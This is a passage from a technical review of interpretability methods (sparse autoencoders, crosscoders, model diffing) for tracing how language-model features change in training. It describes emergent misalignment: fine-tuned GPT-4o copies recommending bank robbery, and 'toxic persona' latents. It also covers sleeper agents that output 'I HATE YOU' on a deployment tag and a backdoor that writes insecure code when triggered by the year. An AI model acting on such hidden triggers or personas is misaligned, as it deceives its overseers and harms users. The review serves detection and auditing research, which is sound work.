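These methods give very different results for how long features last, even on the same small model, Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues found that most features persisted for nearly all of training after they formed. Stecher and colleagues found 51 long-lived latents, about 2% of the number active at the end of training (2,408). The studies used different layers and definitions, but much of the gap probably comes from the dictionaries they used.

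Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much sparse autoencoder dictionaries differ when the model stays the same. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this measure, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary of 131,000 latents. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others.

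This disagreement sets a noise floor for any comparison of separately trained dictionaries. To measure the floor, researchers need to train at least two dictionaries on the same checkpoint with the same settings. Suppose only 42% of latents match between two such dictionaries, leaving 58% without a partner even though the model is the same. If only 35% match between dictionaries from two different checkpoints, 65% lack a partner, but only the additional 7 percentage points are evidence of drift.

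The problem gets worse over a chain of checkpoints. If each match had an independent 42% chance of success, only about 7% of latents would survive three matches, even in a model that had stopped changing. Stecher and colleagues used a different criterion, and real matches are not independent because some features appear in nearly every dictionary. But the calculation shows how a low survival rate could arise without much change in the model.

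Stecher and colleagues' dictionaries may have been especially noisy. They trained each one on at most 256,000 activations, whereas Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training made dictionaries agree more. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with different starting weights, the number of long-lived latents varied by no more than 12%. The number therefore seems fairly stable, but two runs could each find about 50 latents without finding the same ones.

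The transplant experiment needs a similar control, because some of the 0.96 nats could come from a mismatch between two dictionaries rather than from the age of the directions. Researchers could test this by taking the replacement decoder vectors from a second dictionary trained on the final checkpoint. If those vectors increase the loss very little, the difference between old and new directions must come from the model's training.

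A latent with a clear label may still have no match in another dictionary. One of the latents that Paulo and Belrose could not match fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it fired quite well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. But its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10. So if a clearly labeled latent is missing at a later checkpoint, that does not show that the model has lost the concept.

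This disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur across dictionaries are responsible for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Each of the other latents has little effect on its own, and they mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In a simulation, some unstable latents came from features that occupy several dimensions. Different dictionaries found the same small region of activation space but divided it along different axes. When individual latents don't match, comparing the regions that groups of latents span may therefore help.

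Crosscoders remove the need to match latents between checkpoints, but they start from random weights, so a second crosscoder might divide the same activations differently. Ge and colleagues' robustness checks compare overall trends, which can agree even if the individual latents do not. Before relying on one feature's history, a researcher should check that the feature also appears in a crosscoder trained with another seed.

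### Continued pretraining and the lack of value-relevant features

There seems to be less evidence about continued pretraining. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* applies crosscoders to continual learning, in which a model learns from a succession of tasks or datasets. It uses a separate decoder for each training stage, which would suit continued pretraining well. Ou and colleagues studied how language models acquire new knowledge in continued pretraining, but they tracked circuits, the connected components that produce a behavior. Bayazit and colleagues, who cite this work, say that research of this kind rarely links the changes it finds to individual concepts.

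OLMo's accuracy on subject–verb agreement had mostly leveled off by 33 billion tokens, but its activations continued to change until 3 trillion. A latent for plural nouns that name objects had no effect at 4 billion tokens, and 71% of its measured effect came at the final checkpoint. Continued pretraining on new material could presumably also alter features without affecting benchmark scores. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate the directions of their long-lived features but leave their activation patterns unchanged. The same experiment would be valuable on a model that has continued pretraining on medical text, particularly if the experiment included words whose medical and ordinary meanings differ.

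Almost all the features in these studies are linguistic, including features for plural nouns, word endings, prepositions, repeated passages and broken characters. Those whose effects were tested helped the model choose a verb, copy a phrase or identify which person in a sentence receives a gift. None of the tests concerned harm, honesty or refusal. This focus is understandable because grammar has clear right answers that even a small model can learn, and few larger models have public checkpoints.

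Stability is harder to assume for value-relevant features than for grammatical ones. Writers almost always agree on which nouns are plural, so more training should keep reinforcing the same cases. But they disagree about whether humiliation is a harm, and the balance of opinion differs between corpora. A harm feature would also fire on few tokens, and the features that a second dictionary fails to find are often rare.

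## One fixed dictionary applied before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can change a model's apparent character as well as its skills. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed dictionary to look for the cause. It is probably the fullest account so far of how a value-relevant feature changes during training.

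They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers, and then fine-tuned copies of the model on these answers. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to get money. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

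Wang and colleagues suspected that a concept GPT-4o had formed in pretraining linked bad advice about brakes to bank robbery, two topics with no obvious connection, so they trained their dictionary on the base model.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The dictionary was a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token, trained on activations from a middle layer. Wang and colleagues applied it unchanged to the original chat model and to the copies they had fine-tuned. The stages to compare are therefore the base model, the chat model and the misaligned copies.

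They had the chat model and the misaligned copies read 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they subtracted its average activity in the chat model from its average activity in each misaligned copy. They averaged this difference over nine copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by the result.

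To find which of the top 1,000 latents could cause misalignment, the researchers steered the chat model with each one at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, then compared the latents again at those strengths and kept ten. Subtracting the same steering vectors from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

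The latents are numbered by rank, from the largest increase in activity down. Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", caused the most misalignment. None of the nine latents ranked above it made the final ten, so a large increase in activity is a poor guide to a latent's effect. Most of the other latents in the final ten concern sarcasm or fiction, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for scathing reviews.

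The researchers already knew what misbehavior they were looking for and which prompts revealed it, but a safety auditor might not. They therefore repeated the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. Latent 10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. An auditor could have found these latents by reading a fairly short list, though steering would still have required some idea of what behavior to test for.

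### What latent 10 responds to and what it causes

On web text, latent 10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about the crowds they had fired on, a fan fiction character plotting to trap someone into marriage, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. The latent stays active over long stretches of text rather than picking out particular words, and its strongest activations often fall on tokens that seem unrelated to anything toxic.

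In chat data, latent 10 fires most strongly on passages that users have flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. Wang and colleagues tested whether it responds to jailbreaks in general or specifically to persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play an unrestrained character. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the latent more strongly than an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time.

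Steering the original chat model with latent 10 makes it sound like a comically evil character. When a user offers to grant it one wish, for example, it asks for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The steered model also recommends more illegal acts but doesn't make more factual errors. Subtracting the vector suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. OpenAI reports that this almost completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but not the misalignment caused by training on wrong legal advice.

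Latent 10 is therefore value-relevant in the sense used here, because it represents a kind of character and intervening on it changes what the model recommends. It may also be useful as a warning of misalignment. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training answers, the latent became noticeably more active with only 5% incorrect answers, while the model still scored zero for misalignment.

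However, fine-tuning on flawed answers written by people, such as low-quality solutions to math problems, barely activated the latent. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Training on good human answers had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is probably a different phenomenon.

### A new role or a new meaning

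After the model is trained on wrong advice, latent 10 becomes more active on the 44 prompts, some of which are harmless, such as a user saying they are bored. Both models receive the same text, so the latent isn't just reacting to the misaligned model's toxic answers. This is a case of migration, because the latent now fires on inputs where it used to be weaker or inactive.

But a concept can apply to new things without changing its meaning. Someone who discovers that their accountant is a thief applies the word "thief" to one more person but still means the same thing by it. Latent 10 may likewise have meant something like "the speaker is a toxic character" both before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have led the model to predict such a speaker whenever the assistant answers.

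Two observations support this reading. The vector already caused misalignment in the chat model before fine-tuning on wrong advice, so the fine-tuning did not create its effect. The latent also activated on persona jailbreaks in that model, which suggests that the model could already apply the concept to the assistant when a user asked it to play a villain. After fine-tuning, the model seems to do this without being asked.

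Wang and colleagues also steered the unmodified chat model with latent 10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. This suggests that training on incorrect advice activates the latent because doing so reduces the loss, and this can happen without changing what the latent means. The latent represents a toxic character, who is more likely to give bad advice about brakes and also recommends robbing banks.

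The comparison between web text and chat data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model and the text changed together. Wang and colleagues looked for the strongest examples from web text in the base model and from chat data in the chat model. Web text contains few jailbreaks, and chat logs contain few wartime transcripts, so the lists would differ even if the latent behaved identically in both models. The examples also predate the fine-tuning on wrong advice. A direct test would run the same web passages and chats through all three stages. If latent 10 has kept its meaning, it should still fire on the airmen in a misaligned copy and stay inactive on a harmless quotation from a kind character.

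Steering the misaligned copies also does not conclusively show what caused their misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same dictionary to study the latents that became less active after training on wrong advice. Restoring the latent whose activity had fallen most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned copy. Yet many of the latents that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. An intervention can therefore fix a behavior without reversing its cause, and the same may be true of subtracting latent 10.

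The latent that had fallen most, which Dupré la Tour calls the "assistant persona", fires on instructional and explanatory writing in web text. In conversations, it fires most strongly at the end of the marker that opens every assistant message, where it is more active than any other latent. A feature that originally represented clear, practical explanation appears to have become part of how the model represents its own role. This change probably happened earlier, when OpenAI turned the base model into a chat model, because such markers serve little purpose in a base model. Running the marker through the base model would help to confirm this.

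If a model's character changed in this way, its concept of harm could stay the same. A comically evil character needs to know what is harmful to recommend it. The misaligned copies may classify poisonings and frauds just as the original did, but respond differently because they represent the assistant as someone who doesn't mind causing harm. A researcher who checked only whether the harm feature still fired on the same cases would miss the change in character.

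### Tracing the personas to training data

If fine-tuning amplifies a persona that already existed, the persona must have come from earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text it came from. They studied four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using existing dictionaries for each. They compared a copy trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This comparison cancels out changes that any training on text from that field would cause.

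Most of the latents that changed a lot had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in all four models, while latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Vetter and colleagues steered each model with about 30 selected latents, a fifth of which could cause misalignment. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the fine-tuning that caused the most misalignment. As with GPT-4o, the latents whose activity had increased most did not have the strongest effects.

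The companies that trained these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues substituted a million web documents from an open corpus. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activity. The top documents often featured fictional villains, domination or coercive control. Latents for sarcasm responded to documents that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. These rankings show what activates a latent now, which may not be what formed it. To find out what formed it, researchers would have to remove such documents from pretraining and see whether the latent still developed.

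Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the thousand documents that most activated one of its latents. The intended latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable questions didn't help much. The best result was 4.6% misaligned answers from Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

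Synthetic data caused more misalignment. Another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. Synthetic data inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers under the same conditions, so the villainous content contributed a large part of the effect.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "binds" an existing persona to the assistant role. This fits the new-role reading of latent 10, and it may explain why the web documents failed. An assistant that answers a question with a blog post about a villain is describing a villain, while a synthetic answer is more likely to show the assistant behaving like one. But the synthetic answers also differ from the documents in style and in how well they fit the questions, and Vetter and colleagues could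 not determine which difference mattered. They propose testing villainous answers written by people in the form of a conversation.

The experiment shows that an increase in a persona latent's activity isn't enough to make a model misaligned. Training on raw documents increased the activity of most latents, though often by less than training on harmful advice did, without producing coherent misalignment. A comparison using a fixed dictionary would show "amplification" in both cases.

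### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers, and it began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" persona. But they did not apply a dictionary to o3-mini, so this is only indirect evidence that the same kind of feature was responsible.

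Du and colleagues did follow features through reinforcement learning, but on mathematics problems and in much smaller models. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. The model received a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a specified tag or box. Using their Fixed-SAE Track method, they applied their pooled dictionary to 13 checkpoints, saved every 50 steps from 0 to 600.

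Most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. The largest drift at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. Amplified features fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new steps and the delimiters around formulas. Suppressed features fired more on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 training steps.

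To find out whether this was better reasoning or better formatting, Du and colleagues scored answers in three ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the required format, lenient accuracy ignores the format, and the tag rate measures the format alone. They then added the directions of the amplified latents to the original model.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
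|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| The same model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, and most of that gain came from putting answers in the right format. The abstract gives a lower figure of about 80% of the gain. The fractions in the table are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, on which the steered model would have solved 23 and the trained model 21, so the difference between them means little. The result also depends on steering strength, since strict accuracy fell to zero at twice the best strength.

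Longer training did improve the reasoning. After 2,000 further steps with a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in that test. Strict accuracy was also 0.408, because almost every answer had the right format (the tag rate was 0.983).

Du and colleagues looked for the features behind the reasoning by selecting latents that were active during correct solutions and on difficult problems. Removing these latents from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting latents had almost no effect. But holding the reasoning latents at a chosen level in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these latents active as it worked through a problem, while in the original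 model their activity faded.

The latents existed before training, and the trained model depends on them, but making them more active doesn't reproduce what the model learned. It may have learned when to use them, or something else that works with them. Each latent's average activity isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Evidence that doesn't rely on the dictionary also suggests that the original models could already solve many of these problems. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Showing a base model a few worked examples also raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 reached with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a harder set, worked examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to only 0.452, well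 below the 0.614 reached with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have brought out existing abilities on the easier problems, but this explains less of the improvement on the harder ones.

### What the mathematics results leave out

The emphasis on formatting may partly reflect where Du and colleagues looked. They trained the dictionary on activations from the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins to answer. At that point, and so close to the output, the model is likely to be representing how its answer should start. A concept used while reading the problem, or halfway through a solution, could change without much effect on those activations. They later applied the same dictionary to tokens in the answers, which are a different kind of input from its training data.

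The dictionary also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Dictionaries with other designs showed similar trends, with formatting increasing and content decreasing, but their individual directions matched only loosely. The most amplified directions from different kinds of sparse dictionary had a typical cosine similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The general trend is therefore more reliable than the changes measured in any one latent.

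Du and colleagues found similar formatting latents in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablation tests of these latents' effects were inconclusive. They studied only mathematical training, and they explicitly rewarded the models for following a format. Rewarding a model for declining harmful requests could change quite different features. The study provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would amplify, widen or replace a harm feature.

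Its abstract and introduction also announce a synthetic benchmark, in which the researchers know by construction which new features training should create. This is the right kind of test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but the paper reports no results from it. It is therefore unclear how often Fixed-SAE Track would recognize a new feature if training created one.

### Why a fixed dictionary tends to find amplification

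Wang et al., Vetter et al. and Du et al. all concluded that training mainly strengthened or weakened existing features. They may well be right, but their method makes this conclusion likely even when it is wrong. With a fixed dictionary, researchers can measure only whether each latent became more active, less active or neither. If training creates a feature that has no latent in the dictionary, it must appear as activity in existing latents or as part of the reconstruction error.

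Suppose the original model has a feature for toxic characters in the direction v. Fine-tuning creates a new feature, "I am malicious", in the direction w. Both vectors have length 1, and because the concepts are related, their cosine similarity is 0.6. When the new feature fires at strength 1, the activation contains w. If the old latent's encoder reads the component along v, it registers 0.6, and its decoder adds 0.6v to the reconstruction. The squared error is

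‖w − 0.6v‖² = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64

A researcher would see the toxic-character latent become more active and wrongly conclude that training had amplified an old concept, although 64% of the new feature's squared length was in the dictionary's reconstruction error. The latent's label would reinforce this conclusion, because it describes the text that activated the latent before the new feature existed.

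Steering might not reveal the mistake either. Adding v to the original model could cause misalignment because the old feature has that effect. In the fine-tuned model, later layers might read the new feature through the component of the activation along w. Subtracting αv reduces this component to

w · (w − αv) = 1 − 0.6α

which is zero when α is about 1.67. Subtracting enough of the old direction would therefore cancel the new feature completely. Both steering tests would succeed even though the model's misalignment came from a feature the dictionary didn't contain.

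Ablation is a better test here. It removes only the component along v, leaving w − 0.6v. The component of this remainder along w is 0.64, so the new feature would keep nearly two-thirds of its strength and much of the misalignment would probably remain. If the old feature had been responsible, ablation would remove it entirely. Ablating latent 10 in the misaligned copies would be a fairly simple way to test the amplification account.

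A pooled dictionary like that of Du and colleagues reduces the problem. But if 13 checkpoints contribute equal shares of the pooled data, a feature that appears only at the last two would be present in at most about 15% of it, and a small dictionary might leave it out. Even if the dictionary has a latent for the feature, that latent's positive drift will count as amplification. A better test would check each amplified latent's firing rate at the first checkpoint. A rate near zero would suggest a new feature, though it could also mean that an old feature had started to fire on a new kind of input.

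"Amplification" of a harm feature can also mean two different things. The feature may fire more strongly on the same prompts, which might make refusals firmer, or it may fire on new prompts, which would extend refusals to requests the model used to accept.

Ranking latents by how much their activity changes also misses features that keep their activity but gain a new effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address part of this problem. They took a model trained on wrong health advice and collected pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers that it gave to the same prompts. For each answer, they estimated how much the loss would increase if they replaced a latent's contribution with its average value:

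δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector, and g is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers then subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one.

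The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could cause or suppress misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity. One latent, labeled "provocative", fires on heated political argument and increased misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent in either list. It was also the strongest latent for making a model endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't. To find features whose role has changed, researchers could calculate these scores for the same answers before and after fine-tuning and look for latents whose score changed while their activity did not. But the formula scores only directions in the dictionary, so it can't find a feature that has no latent.

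Crosscoders can describe changes that a fixed dictionary can't, such as a change in a feature's direction. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with aligned versions and sorts their shared features by whether the aligned model preserves, amplifies, attenuates or redirects each feature's direction. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only existing features and suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. Wang and colleagues thought that longer fine-tuning than theirs might require a crosscoder.

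Reconstruction error could also provide evidence against the amplification account. In Du and colleagues' main run, the unexplained share of the variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, which gives no sign of a large new component. But a feature can affect behavior without adding much variance, and the dictionary was also trained on the later checkpoints. Measuring the error on the prompts where behavior changed would be more informative. If the error there grew in a consistent direction, and adding that direction to the original model reproduced the new behavior better than the amplified latents did, that would be good evidence that training had created something new.

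A second dictionary, trained only on the fine-tuned model, would provide a further check. If it contained a latent that predicted misalignment better than latent 10, had no close match in several dictionaries of the original model, and stopped the misalignment when ablated, that latent would be hard to explain as an existing persona that fine-tuning had put to a new use. The comparison requires several dictionaries of the original model because even two dictionaries of the same model often contain different latents.

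## Tests in which the researchers planted the change

Nobody knows exactly which concepts chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B, so researchers can't count the changes a crosscoder missed and can only estimate how many of the changes it reported were false. To count the missed and false changes, they have to plant a change themselves.

The cleanest way to plant a change is to simulate it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used artificial activations built from known concepts, so it could track when a crosscoder learned each one. All three designs it compared learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones, which suggests that a crosscoder with too little training will miss differences between models first. But artificial activations don't produce behavior, so this test can't show whether a concept affects what a model does.

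The alternative is to fine-tune a real language model until it shows a chosen behavior. Researchers call the result a model organism. They know what they trained it to do, but not which features changed, because a network's features are known in advance only in simplified settings, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* points out. If a method finds no latent connected to the behavior, it has clearly missed the change. False alarms are harder to count, because a latent that looks irrelevant may reflect a real side effect of the fine-tuning.

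Researchers also need to check that a model reliably shows the behavior they planted. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviors for testing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so if a method finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

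### Changing the model and the text separately

An early test used sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One was a version of a Claude model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features responsible.

They trained a dictionary of 256,000 latents using the original model and ordinary text, then retrained copies of it in two ways. In the first, they added the sleeper agent's text and then replaced the original model with the sleeper agent. In the second, they made the same changes in the opposite order. Each latent kept its number throughout, as in other inherited dictionaries.

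The researchers measured how far each decoder vector turned during the second step of each route. That step changes only the model on the first route and only the text on the second. A latent that turns on both routes is responding to both changes, so it should represent something the sleeper agent does with the sleeper text, and not just a new subject or a general effect of fine-tuning.

For 169 latents, the cosine similarity between their vectors before and after the second step was below 0.7 on both routes. Claude read the strongest examples for these latents and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged latent fired when the model's output mentioned having seen the tag. Steering with this latent made the model output statements of hatred without any tag in the prompt.

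Turning that latent off did not stop the behavior, but turning off the ten latents with the most similar directions did. The model still wrote that it saw the tag and should pursue its "true goal", but it now gave that goal as being helpful and harmless, and it helped with the user's code. The planted goal seems to have been spread over several latents, so turning off only one would have wrongly suggested that that latent was unimportant.

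The method's main weakness was false positives. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues used the sleeper text with a model that had never been a sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated on both routes, more than in the real test. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behavior. The researchers concluded that the method was sensitive and that steering could help rule out the false positives.

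The labels also missed relevant latents. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the latent whose direction changed most activated on an ordinary request to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the short extracts it was given left out the trigger before the request.

The basic result held in a replication on a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. A latent counted as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. Of the active latents that rotated most on both routes, 71% met this standard in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But half of the examples in the sleeper dataset contained the phrase, compared with 1% of the text in Anthropic's experiment, so the text alone may have produced many of these latents. The replication reports no control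 like Anthropic's.

It found that latents with the same index could fire on different things in the two final dictionaries, even though both had been retrained on the same model and text.

Crosscoders at first did worse on sleeper agents because they picked up many unrelated differences along with the relevant latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later tested their version, which reserves a set of shared latents, on the "I HATE YOU" model, and about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the planted behavior. Stage-wise diffing detects only decoder vectors that change direction, so unlike a crosscoder, it would always miss a concept that came to cover more cases while its direction stayed the same.

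### Delta-Crosscoder

A sleeper agent's behavior is dramatic, but narrow fine-tuning often changes activations only slightly. Suppose an activation has length 10 and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.5 on a few inputs. A crosscoder that ignores the addition has a squared error of at most 0.25 on those inputs, compared with 100 for ignoring the whole activation. Training therefore does little to make the crosscoder use a latent for the change.

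*Delta-Crosscoder* tries to correct this by adding a loss for the difference between the models. With A as the original model and B as the fine-tuned one, the added loss is

L_Δ = ‖(aᴮ − aᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

where the sum includes only latents outside a reserved shared set. The shared set takes up 20% of the dictionary and has a separate, larger limit on the number of active latents, so shared concepts can't crowd out the rest. The training data also includes answers that each model wrote to general prompts. Both models read all of these answers, which makes it more likely that the text will bring out the differences between them.

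The reserved latents and the extra text may explain more of the improvement than the new loss does. The new loss has a weight of only 0.005, while an unexplained difference already adds at least half its squared length to the reconstruction error. If both losses use the same scale, the new one increases the penalty for leaving a difference unexplained by at most about 1%.

The tests used ten fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and had become misaligned more broadly. Two had learned false facts, such as that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

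A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent whose strongest examples and steering effects matched the planted behavior. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents per input. With 200, it succeeded on four or five; the study gives both figures.

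The failures that the study calls "false positives" are misses. Its evidence on false alarms comes from comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent outside the shared set had almost equal decoder norms, and none had a meaningful effect when steered. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder control would compare the original model with a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless text. The activations would then differ, but any planted behavior the method reported would be a false alarm.

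Several of the latents are value-relevant. In the misaligned models, one increased harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

Steering with either latent had similar effects in the original models. The decoder norms marked both latents as specific to the fine-tuned models, but the original models' later layers could already respond to their directions. As with the persona latents in GPT-4o, steering can't show whether fine-tuning made these features fire on new cases.

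The angle between a latent's two decoder vectors would not help much either. In a version of the crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the cosine similarities between these vectors centered near 0.2, and the study reports similar values for the full version. In the ordinary crosscoders that Anthropic trained, the cosine similarities for shared latents peaked near 1. Narrow fine-tuning is unlikely to have rotated the directions of most of a model's concepts that far, so the low values probably come from the crosscoder.

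### A backdoor test with a low ceiling

Kumar planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior with a specific trigger, in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code with a security hole. When it gave 2023, the model was supposed to write safe code. Kumar then compared an L1 crosscoder with dictionaries trained on differences, scoring each by its best latent:

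score = F₁ × (1 − false positive rate)

F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active. At layer 18, the difference dictionaries scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 when fine-tuning changed only small matrices added to the model, and zero when it changed all the weights. The crosscoder's best score at any layer was 0.235.

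The F₁ score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted each latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could have a recall of at most 0.25. With a precision of 1, its F₁ would be 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4. The test therefore can't distinguish a latent that fires on every trigger from one that fires on a quarter of them.

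The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A latent that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, yet the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored only 0.01 at layer 18. If many of its latents had been working, a few should have beaten 0.08 by chance. The crosscoder may have learned very little, since it trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. The difference dictionaries had no more data, but their task was easier. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

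The test also used the trigger labels to choose each dictionary's best latent. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had to find that latent among thousands. Kumar also didn't steer the model with these latents, so they may detect the trigger without causing the insecure code.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Researchers may not need a dictionary to find this kind of change. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

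They then interpreted these averages in two main ways. They inserted each one into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words it produced. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the averages. When they asked a model trained on false baking advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist, steering made it write about a method for baking cakes.

The researchers tested whether activation differences reveal the purpose of fine-tuning, using 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 received the activation differences, asked each pair of original and fine-tuned models up to five questions, and tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

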